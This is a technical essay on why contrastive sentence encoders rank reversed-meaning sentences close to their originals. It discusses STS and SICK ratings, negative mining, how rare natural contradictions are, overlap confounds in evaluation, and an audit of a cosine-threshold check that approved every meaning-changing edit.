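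The word "not" is an unreliable guide for the same reason. "The committee did not approve the plan because it was cheap" can mean that the committee withheld approval because of the low price, or that it approved the plan for some other reason. Only the first reading conflicts with the anchor. Sometimes a speaker uses "not" to object to a choice of words, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example "That's not a car, it's a Volkswagen". Similarly, "The committee didn't approve the plan, it adored it" means that "approve" is too weak a word, not that the plan failed.

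### How similar do people find opposites?

Even when two sentences are clearly opposites, it's an open question whether they should count as dissimilar. The ratings in SICK are the usual evidence that people see such sentences as fairly similar.

The SICK team simplified captions of photos and videos, then wrote up to three variants of each. For "The turtle is following the fish", one variant added a detail, another was "The turtle isn't following the fish", and the last was "The fish is following the turtle". The team paired these with the originals and added some pairs of completely unrelated sentences. Ten people rated how related each pair was, from 1 to 5, and also chose its NLI label. Adding up the counts that Marelli and colleagues give for the training and test parts produces this distribution:

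| NLI label | Pairs | Rated 1–2 | Rated 2–3 | Rated 3–4 | Rated 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 2,821 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.8% | 95.1% |
| Contradiction | 1,424 | 0% | 8.3% | 69.8% | 21.9% |
| Neutral | 5,595 | 16.5% | 22.4% | 49.0% | 12.1% |

About 92 per cent of the contradictions are in the upper two ranges, compared with 61 per cent of the neutral pairs. If every pair had the middle rating of its range, the averages would be 4.4 for entailment, 3.6 for contradiction and 3.1 for neutral. The pair about the boys and the smiling man was rated 3.6, even though its second sentence contradicts everything in the first.

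These numbers depend heavily on how the team made the pairs. Most of the contradictions are close copies with a negative word added, while the neutral group includes the unrelated pairs. One team in the 2014 competition detected 86.4 per cent of the contradictions just by looking for negative words. Word overlap alone correlated with the ratings at 0.63. So SICK supports the claim that people find a sentence and its negated near-copy closely related, which is narrower than saying that they find contradictions similar.

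The choice of "related" also matters. Cer and colleagues distinguish relatedness from similarity, noting that "night" and "day" are highly related but not particularly similar. Marelli and colleagues used both terms for the same ratings.

*Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations* (Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch, 2019) cites SICK for the finding that contradictions have high similarity scores, but raters in its own, smaller study gave them low scores. The researchers gave 15 people 13 statements about education, technology and language, and had them write sentences that would be true or false given each statement. From these they made 520 pairs. Ten crowdworkers rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 5, and the researchers ran a separate task for contradiction so that one judgment wouldn't influence the other. The 68 contradictions averaged 1.45, compared with 3.77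 for paraphrases and 0.77 for randomly matched sentences.

The contradictory pairs here share far fewer words than those in SICK and often differ in more than one respect. For example, one writer wrote "There are no good or bad jobs" as the false counterpart to a statement about degrees helping people find good jobs. The lower ratings could come from these differences, from the separate tasks or from the word "similarity", but the study doesn't show which. In both datasets, contradictions still scored lower than paraphrases and higher than unrelated sentences. In SICK, the lowest range contained 922 neutral pairs and no contradictions.

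The STS instructions also put opposites in the middle of the scale. *SemEval-2012 Task 6* (Agirre, Cer and colleagues, 2012) defines STS as graded equivalence of meaning, but its rating guide gives 1 to sentences on the same topic and 2 to those that share some details. An opposite is on the same topic by definition, so it should get at least a 1.

In practice, a conflicting pair can get a higher rating. Cer and colleagues list a pair in which a girl in water wears goggles and a swimming cap in one sentence and neither in the other. The sentences conflict only about what she is wearing, and the pair got a 3.0, the grade for rough equivalence with an important difference. "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe" have nearly the same words but got only 1.8, so high word overlap doesn't guarantee a high rating.

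### Shared topic or agreement

Raters can disagree widely about the canoe pair, which had an average score of 1.8. In *Collective Human Opinions in Semantic Textual Similarity*, Wang, Tao and colleagues (2023) asked 15 language researchers to rate the pair again, and their scores ranged from 0.0 to 3.5. In a larger set of Chinese sentence pairs, adding more raters didn't remove the disagreement on contentious examples.

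People can disagree like this without disagreeing about any fact. *C-STS* (2023), a project in which raters judge similarity in one named respect at a time, describes an ordinary similarity rating as a weighted sum:

sim(s₁, s₂) = Σᵢ wᵢ simᵢ(s₁, s₂), where Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

Here simᵢ is the similarity of the two sentences in respect i, and wᵢ is the weight a rater gives to that respect. Suppose the approval and the rejection have a similarity of 5 for who acted on what (the committee and the plan) and 0 for the outcome. Two raters can understand both sentences correctly and still score the pair differently. A rater who puts 70 per cent of the weight on who acted on what will give the pair 3.5, and one who puts 20 per cent there will give it 1.0.

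The first rater treats similarity as shared topic, which suits search. Someone checking whether the committee approved the plan needs to find a report that the committee rejected it. The second rater treats similarity as agreement, which suits programs that use close sentences interchangeably, such as those that merge duplicate news reports or reuse stored answers. For these programs, a rejection is a worse neighbour to an approval than a sentence about whales is, because they are more likely to retrieve the rejection by mistake.

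The agreement view implies that opposites belong at the bottom of the scale and unrelated sentences in the middle, since unrelated sentences are at least compatible. None of the rating scales above allows for this, because their lowest grade means no connection. The ratings therefore can't refute the agreement view, but they do show that people who use these scales don't treat a contradiction as the greatest distance in meaning.

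Stating in advance which aspect of two sentences to compare should reduce the ambiguity, but it hasn't removed it so far. In *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024) re-annotated the C-STS validation set and found discrepancies in 55 per cent of the examples. They blame errors in the original labels, badly defined conditions and an unclear definition of the task.

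### What the usual tests reward

Most STS tests follow the shared-topic view closely enough to penalize an encoder that pushes opposites too far away. In the earlier toy case, an encoder gets a Spearman correlation of 1 only if it ranks the paraphrase first, the opposite second and the unrelated sentence last. An encoder that ranks the opposite last gets 0.5, the same as the word-overlap score, which ranked the opposite above the paraphrase.

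The penalty can be large on SICK, where contradictions make up 14 per cent of the pairs. If an encoder ranked all 9,840 pairs exactly as the raters did, but moved every contradiction to the bottom, its Spearman correlation would be about 0.78, assuming contradictions are evenly spread within each rating range. The best system in the 2014 competition reached 0.772. The penalty affects published results because Gao and colleagues, and many after them, average their STS scores over seven sets that include SICK.

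Scores on other STS sets change much less. According to Wang, Tao and colleagues, pairs with high word overlap and opposite meanings make up a tiny proportion of existing tests and hardly affect the results. Pushing opposites too far apart therefore lowers an encoder's score on these sets only slightly, and recognizing them barely raises it. In SNCSE, Wang and colleagues took a middle course by training the encoder to score negated sentences below the positive by an amount between a lower and an upper limit.

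## Why are same-meaning pairs easy to make and opposites hard to find?

A program can make a same-meaning pair by copying a sentence. No equally simple operation produces a useful opposite, so opposites have to come from existing text or from someone who writes them. Pairs of opposites are rare in existing text, and the usual search methods tend to discard the ones that do occur.

### Positives from dropout

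In the label-free version of SimCSE, from 2021, each sentence is paired with an exact copy of itself. Gao and colleagues run the sentence through the network twice and use the second vector as the positive for the first. The two vectors differ slightly because of dropout, a standard training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero, with a new random choice on each pass. In BERT, each value subject to dropout has a 10 per cent chance of becoming zero. The training data were a million random sentences from English Wikipedia.

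They also tried altering the copy. The table gives the resulting scores on the development part of STS-B, a standard STS test.

| How the positive differs from the anchor | Score |
|---|---|
| Dropout only | 82.5 |
| Dropout, and 10% of the sentence cropped | 77.8 |
| Dropout, and one word replaced by a synonym | 77.4 |
| Dropout, and one word deleted | 75.9 |
| Dropout, and 15% of words replaced by BERT | 62.2 |
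| No difference, because there is no dropout | 71.1 |
| No difference, because both copies share one mask | 43.6 |

In the last two rows, the anchor and the positive have identical vectors. Their cosine is 1 whatever the network's weights are, so training can only push the negatives away. In both cases, alignment on STS-B pairs that human raters had scored above 4 got much worse during training. Adding more noise by raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the score to 71.0.

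SimCSE averaged 76.3 across seven STS tests when trained without labels, compared with 72.7 for ConSERT and 81.6 for the version of SimCSE trained on human-written NLI pairs. Pairing each sentence with a copy of itself therefore scored only 5.3 points lower than using human-written pairs.

### Why deleting a word is riskier than cropping a photo

Contrastive training on images often makes positives by cropping, flipping, distorting or rotating a picture. Neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, and thousands of them show the same object, so a photo of a dog with a tenth of its area cut off is nearly always still a photo of a dog. A sentence has much less redundancy. If one of the seven words in "The committee did not approve the plan" is deleted at random, there is a one in seven chance that the result is "The committee did approve the plan". Training would then use an opposite as a positive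 and pull its embedding towards that of the original sentence.

*ESimCSE* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which random insertions changed "I like this apple" to "I don't like this apple" and added some nonsense later in the sentence. The edited sentence still had a similarity of 0.69 to the original.

Changed meanings probably explain only part of the lower scores in the table. Replacing a word with a synonym usually preserves the meaning, yet it lowered the score by 5.1 points. Gao and colleagues also found that deleting a word improved alignment but spread the embeddings less evenly than dropout alone did.

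### The length cue

Exact copies also have a drawback, because they always have the same length as the anchor, while random negatives usually don't. Since BERT's starting vectors include each token's position, the encoder can tell how long a sentence is and use this to pick out the positive. To test whether SimCSE had learned to do this, Wu and colleagues compared its similarity scores with human ratings. The average discrepancy was 18.18 points for pairs whose lengths differed by at most three words, and 16.34 for the rest. This is only suggestive, because the sentences in the two groups may also differ in other ways.

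They repeat a few random words or pieces of words in the copy, as in "I like like this apple", which changes the length but not the meaning. This raised SimCSE's STS-B development score from 82.45 to 84.09. Keeping the vectors from earlier batches as extra random negatives raised it to 83.98 alone and to 84.85 when combined with repetition. Lengthening the copy with random stop words (common words such as "the") lowered it to 81.72, so a different length helps only if the added words barely affect the meaning.

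A copy has the same length as its anchor and the same words in the same order. Repeating words in the copy barely changes which words the two share or the order they appear in.

### Back-translation and other ready-made pairs

Back-translation produces positive pairs with different wording. A program translates a sentence into another language and back, which usually yields a paraphrase. The method also scales well. Gao and colleagues got five million pairs from ParaNMT, a dataset built this way.

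Training on those pairs gave an STS-B score of 78.7, below the 82.5 from dropout alone. Pairs of captions for the same photo scored 81.4, duplicate questions from Quora 81.8 and NLI entailments 84.9. Gao and colleagues attribute the entailments' success partly to their low lexical overlap of 39 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for ParaNMT and 60 per cent for the Quora questions.

However, these scores are poor evidence that the positives preserved meaning. When Gao and colleagues used NLI contradictions as positives, the encoder still scored 77.6, only about one point lower than with back-translated pairs.

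### Reversing a sentence requires understanding it

Someone who knows no Finnish can copy "Komitea hyväksyi suunnitelman", and the copy will mean the same thing as the original. To write its opposite, they would need to know that it means "The committee approved the plan" and that "hyväksyi" is the word to change. For a longer sentence, they would also need to know which part is the main claim and whether both versions could be true at once.

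One mechanical way to make an opposite of almost any statement is to put "It is false that" in front of it. But if every opposite in the training data began with those words, an encoder could push them all away just by recognizing the opening, without learning the difference between "approved" and "rejected".

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) noted in *CLINE* that several earlier studies had made positives by synonym replacement or back-translation, but few had paid attention to negatives. They identified the difficulty of obtaining opposite-meaning text as a separate problem, and used WordNet, a database of word relations, to make some by replacing words.

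### How often would random sampling find an opposite?

Suppose that each of a million training sentences has exactly one opposite somewhere in the same million. In a batch of 64, an anchor is compared with 63 other sentences, so the chance that its opposite is among them is 63 in 999,999. Over one epoch, which is a single pass through the data, the expected number of times that an anchor meets its opposite is

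1,000,000 × 63/999,999 ≈ 63

About 63 of the epoch's 63 million comparisons with negatives, or one in a million, involve an opposite. Each pair of opposites that lands in the same batch is counted twice, once from each sentence, so these 63 comparisons come from about 32 pairs. More than 99 per cent of the 15,625 batches therefore contain no pair of opposites.

Collecting more text doesn't help. With M sentences split into batches of N, the expected number that share a batch with their opposite is M(N − 1)/(M − 1), which stays very close to N − 1 as M grows. Each added sentence is one more that could land in a batch with its opposite, but it also makes this less likely for every other sentence.

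Larger batches help only in proportion to their size. With the batch size of 32,768 reported for E5, about 3 per cent of anchors would share a batch with their opposites in each epoch. This very generously assumes that every sentence has an opposite in the corpus. If only one in a hundred did, batches of 64 would bring together fewer than one opposite pair per epoch, and Wu and colleagues train for only one epoch.

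Sorting the corpus by topic first would improve the odds. Suppose a program divided the million sentences into groups of 1,000 on the same topic, put each opposite in the same group as its anchor, and filled every batch from a single group. Each anchor would then have a 63 in 999 chance of sharing a batch with its opposite, which would happen about 63,000 times per epoch. But sorting would also bring anchors together with their paraphrases, which would then become false negatives.

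### Mining similar sentences

Hard-negative mining extends this idea by searching the whole corpus for each anchor. An existing encoder or a keyword search ranks the texts by similarity to the anchor. The program then removes the texts marked as positives and uses some of the highest-ranked remaining texts as negatives for training. Most of this work concerns search, where the anchor is a query and the candidates are passages.

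The main difficulty is that many high-ranked texts are positives that nobody has marked. In *RocketQA*, Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) studied MS MARCO, a dataset of questions from Bing users and 8.8 million passages. People had marked an average of only 1.1 passages per question as answers, because they had looked at just a few candidates. When Qu and colleagues read the top-ranked unmarked passages, they found that about 70 per cent were positives. They then checked each candidate with a cross-encoder, which processes the question and the passage together, and kept as negatives only those it scored as irrelevant with high confidence.

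Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used the cheaper GPT-4o mini to check all the mined negatives in seven datasets, then GPT-4o to re-examine the suspicious cases. They report that up to 56 per cent of the training examples in MS MARCO contained at least one false negative, but their counts, 326,301 out of 485,823, come to 67 per cent. The share was under 3 per cent for a dataset of scientific papers. Since each MS MARCO question had 25 mined negatives on average, and most affected examples across the datasets contained only one or two false ones, the great majority of the negatives were sound.

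Repeated training on false negatives gives the encoder conflicting signals and pushes relevant texts away, according to *ARHN* (2026), which proposes a method for relabelling them. The damage seems modest. On a set of 16 search tests scored from 0 to 1, relabelling the false negatives as positives raised one encoder's average score from 0.508 to 0.515 and a larger encoder's from 0.504 to 0.518. Deleting them instead did not help the larger encoder.

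Opposites are harder to mine. The texts most similar to "The committee approved the plan" would include both its paraphrases and its opposites, if the corpus contains any. The similarity score can't be used to separate them, because an encoder that scored them differently enough would hardly need the training. Mining can therefore supply candidates, but another method is needed to identify which of them contradict the anchor.

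Some methods avoid the search by making negatives out of vectors. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *HNCSE*, take the vectors closest to an anchor, mix them in pairs and use the mixtures as new hard negatives:

u = αG₁ + (1 − α)G₂, scaled to length 1

where G₁ and G₂ are two of the close vectors and α sets the proportions. This raised the average of a BERT-based SimCSE on seven STS tests from 76.25 to 78.27. The method can make any number of hard negatives, but a mixture doesn't correspond to any sentence, so nobody can check whether it contradicts the anchor. Its success shows that close negatives can improve STS scores without being opposites.

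### How rare are contradictions in ordinary text?

In *It’s a Contradiction—No, it’s Not*, Ritter, Downey and colleagues (2008) searched for contradictions in statements extracted from 117 million web pages. They looked for relations that should have only one answer, such as a person's birthplace, and collected cases where the pages gave several. Of 8,844 pairs that seemed to conflict, only 110, or 1.2 per cent, were real contradictions.

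The other pairs were compatible, for several reasons. Mozart was born in both Salzburg and Austria, because Salzburg is in Austria. A person can die of both renal failure and kidney failure, which are the same thing, and can be born both in a city and in a year. Two birth years for John Sutherland may belong to two men of that name. Ritter and colleagues built a program to filter out such cases, but when they set it to balance accuracy and coverage, it found 29 per cent of the real contradictions, and more than half of the pairs it selected were not contradictions. About half of those errors came from ambiguous names.

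The search shows that two statements with the same subject and verb but different endings are usually compatible. However, 1.2 per cent isn't a rate for text in general, because the search covered only 20 relations, and a fifth to a quarter of those allowed more than one answer.

Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) give a more recent estimate in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. They took 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia and used a language model to search the rest of it for conflicting statements. The model flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them, or 3.3 per cent of the 700. This is a lower bound because the search can miss conflicts, and its margin of error is 1.6 to 5.0 per cent. At that rate, the whole encyclopedia would contain at least 38 million facts that conflict with another.

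Contradictions are numerous in absolute terms but hard to find. For a dataset of real examples, Semnani and colleagues began with 89,300 facts from important articles. Automatic filtering reduced these to 1,880, checks against the source paragraphs left 955, and people judged 331 of those to be contradicted elsewhere. By comparison, Gao and colleagues had 314,000 contradictions available from NLI data. The natural examples are also an odd selection. More than half are conflicting numbers, and 42 per cent of these differ by just one, often in a date. Such pairs could teach an encoder about years, but few of the examples are opposites such as a committee approving a plan in one article and rejecting it in another.

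Sentences with opposite meanings are hard to find in existing text, probably because authors try not to contradict themselves and Wikipedia's editors remove contradictions when they notice them. People do contradict each other in reviews and debates, but they rarely do it by repeating the other side's sentence with one word changed.

### Negation is common, but matching pairs are not

Opposite-meaning pairs are rare even though negation is common. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, found words such as "not" and "never" in 8.7 per cent of sentences in Wikipedia, 28 per cent in books and between 22 and 30 per cent in reviews and conversations. At the Wikipedia rate, SimCSE's million training sentences would include about 87,000 negated ones, but they almost never include the same sentence without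 the negation.

Negation is much rarer in some NLI data than in ordinary English. Only 1.2 per cent of the sentences in SNLI, the photo-caption corpus of Bowman and colleagues, contain a negation, because people describe what is in a picture. A third of SNLI's pairs are contradictions, so at most about 7 per cent of the contradictions can include a negated sentence. In MNLI, the corpus of Williams and colleagues with texts from many genres, 22.6 per cent of sentences contain a negation, which is similar to ordinary English.

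Even where negation occurs, it often doesn't affect the label. Hossain and colleagues examined 100 pairs with negation from each corpus and found that removing it would leave the label unchanged in 48 per cent of the SNLI pairs and 52 per cent of the MNLI pairs. In one SNLI pair, the premise that a shirtless man is performing with a baton entails that a man is doing things with a baton. The negation is in "shirtless", and the entailment would still hold if the man were wearing a shirt.

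Researchers who needed contradictions have therefore often made their own. One set in Stanford NLP's *Stanford Contradiction Corpora* was made by adding negative words to sentence pairs, though the corpora also include contradictions from existing inference tests and a "real-life" collection. Ritter and colleagues cite a detector, built by de Marneffe and colleagues in 2008, that found 19 per cent of the contradictions in a standard inference test. Only 23 per cent of the pairs it flagged were actually contradictions.

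### Fact-checking data and revision histories

Fact-checking datasets are useful as training data because they pair claims with evidence that supports or refutes them. Semnani and colleagues point out that the refuted claims usually come from altering true statements. The datasets are therefore not a natural source of opposites, and their quality depends on whoever made the alterations.

Revision histories are closer to a natural source of conflicting pairs. When an editor corrects "Seven members voted for the plan" to "Five members voted for the plan", the two versions share almost every word and usually conflict. VitaminC, one of the fact-checking datasets that Semnani and colleagues list, uses such Wikipedia edits. But many edits only fix spelling or style, and others update a fact that was true when someone wrote it. For example, a sentence naming last year's mayor is compatible with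 one naming this year's. Someone still has to read both versions to see which kind of edit it was.

Wikipedia's editors also tag passages that seem inconsistent, and the WikiContradict dataset builds on these tags. Semnani and colleagues found that editors had since resolved many of the tagged cases, which makes the labels less reliable.

### How current models get their negatives

Current embedding models rely mainly on random negatives and mining. The *Douyin Multimodal Embedding Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which the first stage of training uses large batches of random negatives and the second adds mined ones where they are available, after a filter has removed candidates too similar to the positive. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), a survey, finds that the top five models on a widely used benchmark all combine several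 techniques, including mining, filtering and synthetic data. It reports that adding a fixed set of mined negatives improved results on a search measure by 6 to 7 per cent and increased training time by a third. Mining again during training improved results by 26 per cent but tripled the training time.

Most search datasets contain only queries and positives, so developers must choose the negatives themselves, and their rules are mostly designed to avoid false negatives. *KaLM-Embedding-V2* (2025) samples seven negatives from the candidates ranked 50th to 100th. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes models for finding images of document pages, takes the highest-scoring candidates whose similarity to the query is less than 95 per cent of the positive's.

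These rules would tend to exclude opposites, because they discard any sentence that scores as too similar to the anchor, whether it is a false negative or a contradiction. In the earlier example, the anchor's paraphrase scores 0.85 and its opposite scores 0.93. The 95 per cent rule sets the limit at 0.81, so it removes the opposite. The ranking rule would very likely skip it too, because a sentence that differs from the anchor in one word should rank well above 50th.

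Other rules are more likely to keep opposites as negatives. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) replaces a mined negative during training if its initial score was below 0.4, or once its score is below 0.7 and has fallen by more than a sixth. An opposite that started at 0.93 would stay in use until its score fell below 0.7. In *Boosting Data Utilization for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2025), GPT-4o rates up to 40 candidates per query for completeness and accuracy, using the positive as a reference, and discards those that score well on both. A passage that contradicts the positive should score poorly on accuracy and so remain a negative. If fewer than 30 negatives remain, a language model writes more, although *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) warns that generated negatives can contain telltale patterns.

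No mining rule can select an opposite that the corpus doesn't contain, which *When Hard Negatives Hurt* describes as a basic limit. Developers also have little reason to look for opposites as long as they judge their models by search results, because a report that a proposal was rejected is a good match for a question about whether it was approved. For example, *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) reports leading results for a new family of open models on RTEB, a retrieval benchmark.

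Some training data even use opposing texts as positives. Thakur and colleagues left ArguAna, one of their seven datasets, out of the relabelling because its queries are arguments and its correct answers are counterarguments. Training on ArguAna therefore pulls the embeddings of an argument and its rebuttal together. The dataset has only 4,065 training examples, but it belongs to a collection that developers have used for several well-known encoders.

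## Does an encoder trained without opposites notice when a meaning is reversed?

Reversing a sentence's meaning by changing one word usually shifts the embedding from such an encoder, but only slightly. Rewording the whole sentence shifts it much further, even if the meaning stays the same. As a result, a sentence often has a higher cosine similarity to its opposite than to a paraphrase. Encoders differ a great deal in how well they separate the two, and some tests make them look worse than they are.

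### Counting shared words is enough to solve the training task

In the label-free version of SimCSE, the positive contains all of the anchor's words and a random negative contains few of them. An encoder could therefore solve the training task by counting shared words. Suppose its similarity score were simply the shared-word cosine from the committee example. The positive, an exact copy, would score 1. If each of 63 random negatives scored 0.2, because most English sentences contain words like "the", the loss at a temperature of 0.05 would be

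log(1 + 63 × exp((0.2 − 1)/0.05)) ≈ 0.000007

Training would correct almost nothing in this encoder, even though the encoder would give the sentence in which the committee rejects the plan a score of 0.75 and the paraphrase about the panel only 0.20.

Feature suppression occurs when a network learns an easy cue that solves the training task and leaves a harder cue unlearned. Experiments on images show it clearly because the cues are easy to separate. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) describes a test of contrastive training on pictures that vary in shape, texture and colour. After training, a simple classifier could predict texture and colour accurately from the embeddings but did poorly on shape, and pictures of different shapes had very similar embeddings.

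The evidence for sentences is less direct. Wang and colleagues attribute the high similarity that SimCSE gives to a sentence and its negation, typically 0.93, to feature suppression. But a high score doesn't show where the problem arose. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) cites two studies from 2020 in which BERT-like language models were largely insensitive to negation even without contrastive training. Contrastive training with random negatives may simply fail to correct a weakness the models already had.

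Positives worded differently from the original sentence, such as NLI entailments, make counting shared words less reliable. But an encoder can still pick them out by topic, without learning the difference between approving and rejecting something.

### Does the word "not" get too little weight?

Another possible cause is the tendency of contrastive training to favour words that reveal a sentence's topic. Kurita and colleagues measure how much a word w reveals by its information gain, which is how much its presence changes the expected frequencies of the words around it:

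KL(w) = Σᵥ P(v|w) log( P(v|w) / P(v) )

Here P(v) is the share of word v in the whole corpus, and P(v|w) is its share in sentences that contain w. Suppose a corpus covers four equally common topics that have almost no vocabulary in common. If w occurs in only one topic, the other words from that topic are about four times as common in sentences that contain w as in the whole corpus, so the information gain of w is about log 4, or 1.39. If w occurs equally often in all four topics, the shares of other words barely change, and its information gain is close to 0.

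To find each word's actual weight in the embedding, Kurita and colleagues used integrated gradients. This method starts from a blank sentence made of padding tokens, gradually changes it into the real one, and adds up how strongly each word affects the embedding along the way. In their example sentences, "guitar", "hat" and "horse" gained weight during SimCSE training, while "is" lost it.

"Not" can occur in a sentence about anything, so its information gain should be low, and contrastive training should give it little weight. This is an inference, since Kurita and colleagues report no results for "not", and information gain explains only about a third of the variation in word weights even after SimCSE training. A large weight also doesn't guarantee that a word moves the embedding in a distinctive direction, so "approved" and "rejected" could both have large weights and still move it in nearly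 the same direction.

Training on opposites doesn't seem to remove the weighting either. Information gain explained 30.8 per cent of the variation for the version of SimCSE that uses human-written contradictions as hard negatives, compared with 32.4 per cent for the label-free version. So if "not" does get a low weight, the lack of opposites may not be the main reason.

A more direct test is to identify which words an encoder's similarity scores depend on. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, split the score of a sentence pair into contributions from pairs of tokens, one from each sentence. ("Siamese" means the same network encodes both sentences.) The encoders relied mostly on nouns and verbs. The strongest 5 per cent of the contributions added up to 77 per cent of the score on average, though this varied enormously between sentence pairs.

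Negation did have an effect in some of their examples. One encoder correctly matched "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other, and the word "poorly" lowered the score of another pair. But the method worked only on encoders that the researchers had modified and retrained on STS data. In *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers*, Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2024) extended it to unmodified encoders and concluded that these mostly ignore negation. That supports the inference about "not", but it doesn't establish that low information gain is the cause.

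### Why ordinary test sentences exaggerate the problem

One way to test whether an encoder notices reversals is to compare its cosines for same-meaning and opposite-meaning sentence pairs. The usual summary is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-meaning pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen opposite-meaning pair, with ties counting as half. For example, ten pairs in each group give 100 comparisons, and if the same-meaning pair scores higher in 80 of them and lower in 20, the AUROC is 0.80. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and an AUROC of 0 means that every opposite-meaning pair scores higher than every same-meaning pair.

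The result depends on the words that the sentences in each pair share. Frias measured lexical overlap as the number of distinct words that occur in both sentences divided by the number that occur in either. "The committee approved the plan" and "The committee rejected the plan" share three of five distinct words, an overlap of 0.60. The paraphrase "The panel gave the proposal its consent" shares one of nine with the first sentence, an overlap of 0.11.

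The difference was even larger in Frias's sentences. Average overlap with the anchor was about 0.72 for reversals written in the natural way and about 0.06 for full rewordings. People tend to reverse a sentence by inserting or swapping a word, but they restate it by replacing most of the words. A test made from such sentences therefore compares opposites that share most of the anchor's words with paraphrases that share very few.

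Frias ran a test of this kind on nine encoder configurations and two tasks, 18 combinations in all. The AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of them and at most 0.040 in the other five, meaning the encoders almost always scored reversed sentences above paraphrases. Each anchor supplied one pair to each group, so a perfect result in either direction would happen by chance only about once in 500 tries. The effect is real for these sentences, but it doesn't show that the encoders ignore meaning. They could register the reversal and still score the paraphrase lower because it changes so many more words, a problem called an overlap confound.

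Earlier findings may suffer from the same confound. Frias cites a 2019 study by Blagec and colleagues in which every model scored negated sentences and sentences with antonyms above sentences that were similar in meaning, with average cosines of 0.93 to 0.999. The study used naturally assembled groups of sentences, in which the opposites probably had the higher word overlap.

### What happens when the overlap is equal

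To separate the two effects, Frias used a two-by-two design, in which each anchor has four partners. Two agree with it and two contradict it, and in each case one partner has high overlap and the other low overlap. For "The committee approved the plan", the four partners could be these (with the overlap in brackets):

| | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The committee approved the proposal (0.60) | The panel gave the proposal its consent (0.11) |
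| Opposite meaning | The committee rejected the plan (0.60) | The panel denied the proposal its consent (0.11) |

The natural test compares the bottom left cell with the top right one. Comparing the two cells in a column holds the overlap constant, so only the meaning differs. Comparing the two cells in a row holds the meaning constant and checks how strongly the encoder responds to wording.

Frias's test has two tasks, each with four cells of ten pairs, for a total of 80 pairs. One task is to tell whether two hypotheses are the same, and the other is to tell whether a rewritten instruction keeps the original's constraint. Frias matched the overlap for each anchor before running any encoder, so the encoders' scores could not influence the choice of sentences.

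All nine configurations responded strongly to wording, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1.000. Most also did better than guessing on meaning, where the AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815, with medians of 0.740 for the hypotheses and 0.728 for the instructions. The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, did better still at telling complete reversals from paraphrases with a matching overlap of about 0.72. They scored 0.900 and 0.895 on the hypotheses, and 0.790 and 0.820 on the instructions.

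When the reversal and the paraphrase overlapped equally with the original sentence, the reversal moved the embedding further in 29 of 36 comparisons. Without this control, the full rewording moved the embedding 2.6 to 10.3 times as far as the reversal in all 180 comparisons. Frias briefly treated those 180 comparisons as a main result but dropped the claim when a review showed that the overlap was unequal.

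The sample is small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for bge's score of 0.900 runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons at matched overlap were clearly better than chance. One annotator labelled all the pairs, and one language model generated the sentences, which are mostly short instructions from software and medicine. Frias also compared finished encoders without varying their training data, so the test can't show whether the stronger encoders had seen more opposites.

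*Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compares negated sentences with randomly altered ones and also reports large differences between encoders. A good encoder should place the negated sentences further from the original than the others, so that the two sets of scores hardly overlap. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two sets can't be told apart, the overlap was 0.02 in the best example shown and 0.98 for an encoder based on the MPNet network, though the two results come from different data. The method detected negation less well in longer sentences, presumably because averaging the token vectors dilutes the effect of "not" among many other words.

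### A deployed check that approved every change

Some programs use a cosine threshold to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Frias audited one that was supposed to raise an alarm if a rewritten instruction no longer matched the original. The alarm went off when the cosine fell below 0.60. Frias tested the program on 56 edits that changed the meaning of an instruction, and it missed all of them because their cosines were between 0.832 and 0.9997. One edit changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness into an instruction to administer it, and that pair scored 0.96.

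The check also approved all 15 faithful rewrites, so it approved everything. The threshold was clearly too low, but a better one would hardly have helped. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful edits that a check catches and the share of faithful rewrites that it lets through. Guessing gives 0.5, and no threshold gave this encoder more than 0.58, even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data. The encoder was also among the weakest in the two-by-two test, where it scored 0.535 and 0.440.

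Besides opposites, the 56 edits included deleted constraints, changed quantities and weakened obligations. Weakening "must" to "should", which changes a sentence without contradicting it, produced the worst results, with an AUROC of 0.000 on one set of edits and 0.125 on another. Changed quantities scored 0.160 and 0.067, while negations scored 0.433 and 0.442, close to guessing. These figures also reflect the overlap confound, because the faithful rewrites tended to change more words than the harmful edits.

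The best threshold depends on overlap for stronger encoders too. It differed between high-overlap and low-overlap pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. An AUROC of 0.9 at a fixed overlap is therefore of limited use to a program that must apply one threshold to every pair. Frias tried five thresholds found in real software on all nine configurations and both tasks. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

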